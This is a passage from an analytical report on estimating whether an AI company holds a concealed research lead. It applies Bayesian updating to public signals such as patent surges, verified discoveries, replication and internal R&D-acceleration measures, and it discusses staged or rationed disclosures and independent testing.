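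1. **Publication falls while hiring continues.** Compare papers with the number of researchers, using job profiles and other public information. Zeki Data tracked 20,900 people at ten companies this way, although it may have missed some. Suppose a company grows from 400 researchers to 800 while its papers fall from 200 a year to 100. Papers per researcher have fallen to a quarter of their old level. If half of the 800 now work on products, the fall among the rest is only to a half. The company may be withholding papers, but the observer should check for a new publication policy before suspecting a breakthrough.

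2. **Costs fall or performance improves by more than known causes can explain.** Suppose a service that cost $100 to run now costs $40. Cheaper chips should have cut the cost by 20%, and published software methods by a further 25%, which would bring it to $60. The remaining $20 needs another explanation. An undisclosed discovery is one possibility, but so is a cheap electricity contract. If rivals' costs have also fallen to $40, the observer has probably underestimated the effect of the known causes.

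3. **A large amount of work appears at once.** Check whether it is new. The end of wartime secrecy in 1945 released a stock of old inventions, and Gross's figures imply that the patent office granted nearly 4,800 of the formerly secret applications he identified between that December and 1950. Those filed in 1940 and 1941 had taken about two and a half years longer than similar applications. Anyone who counted grants would have dated the inventions to peacetime, while the filing dates put them in the war. For papers, older drafts, dated experiments and authors who have since left the company can show when the work was really done.

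## Combine the evidence into a judgement

The clues in public records often disagree. A company may file many more patents and publish impressive proofs, then see a rival match them within weeks. An observer can use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how far each finding should change an opinion. The result is only as reliable as the probabilities the observer puts in, but writing them down lets other people challenge them one at a time.

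### Three findings about one company

An observer considers three hypotheses about a hypothetical AI company. The company may have an open lead and let its discoveries reach public records much as it always has, it may have a concealed lead and hide most of its discoveries, or it may have no lead. Before looking at any records, the observer gives these hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

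For each finding, the observer then estimates three likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the finding if a particular hypothesis is true. The new probability of each hypothesis is:

**new probability = old probability × likelihood / sum of these products for all three hypotheses**

The first finding is a surge in the company's patent filings. The observer sets the likelihood of a surge at 0.3 if the company has an open lead and 0.1 if it has a concealed lead, since a company that hides its inventions would seldom file more patents. The likelihood is also 0.3 if there is no lead, because filing campaigns and legal strategy cause surges too. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.06, 0.01 and 0.21, which add up to 0.28. Dividing each product by 0.28 gives updated probabilities of 0.21 for an open lead, 0.04 for a concealed lead and 0.75 for no lead.

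Next, the company publishes discoveries from an unreleased model, and outside experts verify them. Finally, rivals quickly match those discoveries, which is much more likely if the company was never ahead.

| | Open lead | Concealed lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of the patent surge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the patent surge | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
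| Likelihood of the verified discoveries | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the verified discoveries | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of quick replication | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Probability after quick replication | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The likelihood ratio measures how well a finding separates two hypotheses by dividing the finding's likelihood under one by its likelihood under the other. For an open lead versus no lead, the ratio is 12 for the verified discoveries and 0.375 for the quick replication. It is 1 for the patent surge, which therefore doesn't change the odds, though it might have attracted the most attention. Multiplying the three ratios gives 4.5, which turns prior odds of 2 to 7 into odds of 9 to 7.

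If rivals had failed to match the discoveries quickly, the likelihoods for the last step would have been 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of an open lead would have risen to 0.91. An observer who can wait a few months will therefore learn more from whether rivals match the discoveries than from another count of patents.

### When there is no burst

In another case, the observer starts from the same priors but finds no burst in any record. The observer estimates the probability of this at 0.4 if there is an open lead, because some leads are too recent to show, and at 0.95 if there is a concealed lead or none.

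| | Open lead | Concealed lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of no burst | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Silence halves the probability of an open lead but leaves the odds between a concealed lead and no lead at 1 to 7. Those two possibilities become slightly more probable only because an open lead has become less probable. Further silence would make an open lead less probable still, without changing those odds. If the observer waits until an open lead would have only a 5% chance of staying invisible, and still sees nothing, the probabilities become 0.01 for an open lead, 0.12 for a concealed lead and 0.86 for no lead.

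A very long silence can also count against a concealed lead, because secrets leak. If only half of concealed leads would stay hidden that long, the probability of one falls to 0.07. But this inference depends on how well companies keep secrets, and an observer who knows little about that should not rely on it.

An 11% chance of a concealed lead is far too low to support an accusation, though it may justify an inexpensive check. An inquiry certain to uncover a lead if one existed would be worth its cost if the discovery were worth more than about nine times that cost. It is best to set thresholds like this in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments do so when they plan for advanced AI, using observable triggers.

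### Where the numbers come from

The likelihoods above are invented. For a real company, the observer should start with how often the same finding has occurred in similar cases. For example, to estimate the chance of a patent surge without a lead, the observer could take 200 companies that nobody thought were ahead and count how many doubled their filings within some two-year period. If 60 did, the estimate would be 0.3.

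The likelihoods for a lead are harder to defend because there are few known cases, especially of concealed leads. The observer should try a range of values and report how much the answer changes. Only the ratios between the three likelihoods for a finding matter, so multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change the answer.

The weakest number in the example is the 0.05 chance that a company with no lead publishes verified discoveries from an unreleased model. That might suit an ordinary company, but it is much too low for a leading AI company in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such discoveries that autumn, and they cannot both have been ahead of each other. With other values, the same three findings give very different answers:

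| Chance of such discoveries with no lead | Final probability of an open lead |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the three findings together make an open lead less likely than it was at the start. The discoveries are still impressive, but they no longer distinguish the company from its rivals, and their quick replication is evidence against a lead.

#### Evidence counted twice

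Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each one takes account of the findings before it. Suppose the observer treats the verified discoveries and a rise in the company's published papers as separate findings with the same likelihoods. If those papers report the discoveries, the observer has counted the same evidence twice, and the probability of an open lead rises from 0.56 to 0.94.

The remedy is to estimate how probable the papers are given both the hypothesis and the discoveries. A company that announces a discovery will almost always publish a paper on it, whether or not it has a lead, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate stays at 0.56. The same applies to several news reports of one announcement, or to a patent on an algorithm that the company has already published.

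Large batches can distort the judgement most. Proofs that one company releases together are not independent, so the observer should treat the batch as a single finding and consider its size when choosing the likelihoods. Treating ten proofs from one model as independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 12, would multiply the odds by about 62 billion.

#### Different starting points

Two people can agree on every likelihood and still disagree about the company, because they start with different priors:

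| Prior probabilities (open, concealed, none) | After the three findings | After no burst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.01, 0.43 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.79 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.01, 0.80 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.93 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.04, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |

Silence slightly strengthens the suspicion of the person in the last row, who already suspected a concealed lead. No amount of silence can settle the question for the person in the second row, who thought a concealed lead was unlikely.

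Priors should therefore come from evidence outside the records, such as how much computing power each company has. The number of rivals also helps set them. If there are five similar companies and a 50% chance that one of them has a lead, each starts with a 10% chance. The 30% prior in the example is reasonable only for a company with some known advantage over the others.

### Actors who know they are watched

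The calculation so far assumes that the company ignores who is counting its results when it decides what to publish. Governments have long faced a similar decision about their military secrets. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, explains that a rival who doesn't know about a weapon won't be impressed by it, but a rival who does know may find a way to counter it. The article also argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability they can duplicate. A mathematical proof fits that description well, because a company that publishes one can use the same model to find more. The method it used to train the model doesn't fit, because rivals could copy it.

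*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It may do so as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a dangerous confrontation, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The last has a close parallel in business, where a company losing customers or investors has a strong reason to show its best work. A sudden display can therefore be a sign of need as well as strength.

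Jensen and colleagues point out that most states hide or exaggerate their military power, which biases the historical record, so the CSIS study relies partly on formal models. The cases of IBM and GCHQ suggest that anyone estimating likelihoods for AI companies has the same problem.

#### Staged bursts

A company with no lead can stage a burst to raise money or discourage rivals. In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a company with no lead would do this successfully when it would not otherwise have published such discoveries. The likelihood of verified discoveries with no lead then rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and the final probability of an open lead falls from 0.56 to 0.31.

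Verifying the discoveries can't rule out staging, because they may be real but saved up, or produced by paying for a huge number of attempts. If a strong model solves 10% of the problems it tries and a weak one solves 1%, at $1,000 an attempt, then publishing 300 solutions takes about 3,000 attempts and $3 million with the strong model, or 30,000 attempts and $30 million with the weak one. A company that hopes to raise billions could easily decide that the extra $27 million is worth spending.

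An observer should therefore give most weight to achievements that a weak actor could produce only by using far more resources than it would gain. A high success rate on problems that someone else chose, with a limit on attempts, is much harder to stage than a long list of solutions.

A state or company can also use disclosure to waste a rival's resources. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a government might reveal part of a capability so that competitors spend money on defences against something they only half understand. In AI, even a rumour can have this effect, as when one led OpenAI to set its agents to work on the Clay prize problems. Nobody is known to have spread that rumour to waste OpenAI's resources, but another company could try this tactic.

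Staging may also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can gain speed by accepting less safety. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A state that mistook a staged burst for a real lead might take risks to catch up with a rival that was not ahead.

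#### Rationed releases

A strong actor could do the opposite and release its discoveries slowly enough to avoid attention. Suppose a company normally produces 50 results a year, so that 74 would count as a burst. It could publish 70 every year without crossing that threshold. But over two years it would publish 140 results instead of the expected 100, which is above the two-year threshold of about 133. Testing longer periods as well as single years would therefore reveal the excess.

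A more patient company could publish 55 a year, and the total would take about 20 years to cross the threshold. By then, rivals would probably have made the same discoveries. An observer can catch a company that rations its releases carelessly by counting them, but needs different evidence to catch a careful one, such as a result that depends on several unpublished ones.

Organisations sometimes stay silent for reasons other than strategy. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, notes that governments sometimes decide what to conceal through bureaucratic habit and standard classification rules. Similarly, a company's lawyers can delay the publication of all results, even unimportant ones, without anyone intending to hide a lead.

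### Measures from inside companies

Measures of the research itself would be more direct than public records. In a RAND report that language models drafted under researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They expect outsiders' estimates of this speedup from indirect signals to be "far less reliable" than the companies' own monitoring.

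Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effect this has. The table pairs five of them with ordinary events that could produce the same change.

| Measure | Change that would suggest a lead | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls much faster than before | Better data, larger training runs |
| Researchers' time | They write less code and spend more time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
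| Number of researchers | It falls while results keep improving | Funding cuts, changes in the job market |
| Use of computing | AI that works inside the company takes a larger share | More safety testing |
| Computing's share of research spending | It rises | More expensive chips |

None of these measures is enough alone. Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers could even grow as AI improves, because people become more valuable while some steps still need them. The first measure is the closest to research progress, but it tracks the cost of reaching a given score and can miss the best score anyone can reach. A company might reach 50% on a test more cheaply every year while its best result stayed at 75%.

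Even so, one such measure can provide evidence of a lead that the absence of a burst in public records cannot. Suppose the company with no burst reveals that the computing it needs to reach a fixed score fell tenfold in a year, when a threefold fall had been normal. If the likelihood of this result is 0.6 with either kind of lead and 0.1 with no lead, the probabilities of the two kinds of lead and of no lead change from 0.10, 0.11 and 0.79 to 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. The total probability of a lead rises from 21% to 61%, but outsiders still can't tell whether the company is hiding discoveries or hasn't had time to publish them.

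#### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), a rare view of the lab's own research, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved. Yet AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters or more of the work had risen from 44% in April to 91% in September.

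About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If that figure and the share written mostly by AI cover the same changes, at least 79% of all changes were written mostly by AI and needed repeated human help. The share that AI writes is now so high that it can barely rise further, so it will be of little use for measuring future progress. The share that did not need repeated human help, about 12%, is a better measure.

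In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both this statement and the October report could be true, although they seem to conflict. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without making models arrive sooner if the remaining work were hard enough. The situation may also have changed, as Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

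The two statements also had different audiences. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions, while an interview is a chance to impress customers and recruits. The lab had reason to try to impress them, because it had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic by August and had missed three release deadlines for one model, according to Fortune (2026). These incentives do not show that either statement is false, but they are a reason to give more weight to the percentages than to the words "significant" and "major".

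Outside testing suggests that Google had caught up but was not ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model 53 points on an index of several tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was only 12 points above Google's latest Flash model, though 23 above its previous model outside the lighter Flash range.

Better figures might not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop held in July 2025, when the leading companies were already using AI throughout their research. Some observers saw this as a step towards fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. An observer can make such disagreements more useful by asking each side what figures it expects in a year's time.

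### The disclosure that would help most

The figures companies choose to publish are unlikely to be enough. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and to omit weak ones or report them selectively. A company concealing a lead would also keep quiet, so a missing figure, like a missing burst, could mean either that the company has no lead or that it is hiding one.

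They suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially, including how companies use their computing, and possibly combine them into totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets but hide differences between companies. If one of five companies improved its efficiency tenfold and the other four twofold, the average would be 3.6, and nobody could tell from it whether one company was far ahead or all five were about level. To find a lead, governments would need separate figures for each company.

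The most useful additional evidence would come from a larger, regular version of the ten-problem test from February 2026. An independent body would give every leading company's best internal model the same problems and the same limit on computing. The results would not depend on how many discoveries a company had published or how many problems it had tried before, so they could distinguish a concealed lead from no lead. They would also allow a direct comparison with rivals, which a company's own figures cannot provide.

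A company could cheat by submitting a model weaker than its best. The testers would need to see which models use the company's internal computing, and could then ask why a model that did much of the company's research was missing from the test. They would also need problems from several fields, since a model that is best at mathematics may not be best at designing experiments.

Companies may resist because each would reveal something about its position, and one that took part alone would do so without learning where its rivals stood. Sarma and colleagues describe the same obstacle to sharing measures of AI's role in research, and suggest industry agreements or arrangements that governments help to set up. Until something like that exists, the easiest improvement is for companies to publish the number of attempts and the dates of discovery with each batch of results, so that outsiders could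 replace two of their weakest guesses with facts.
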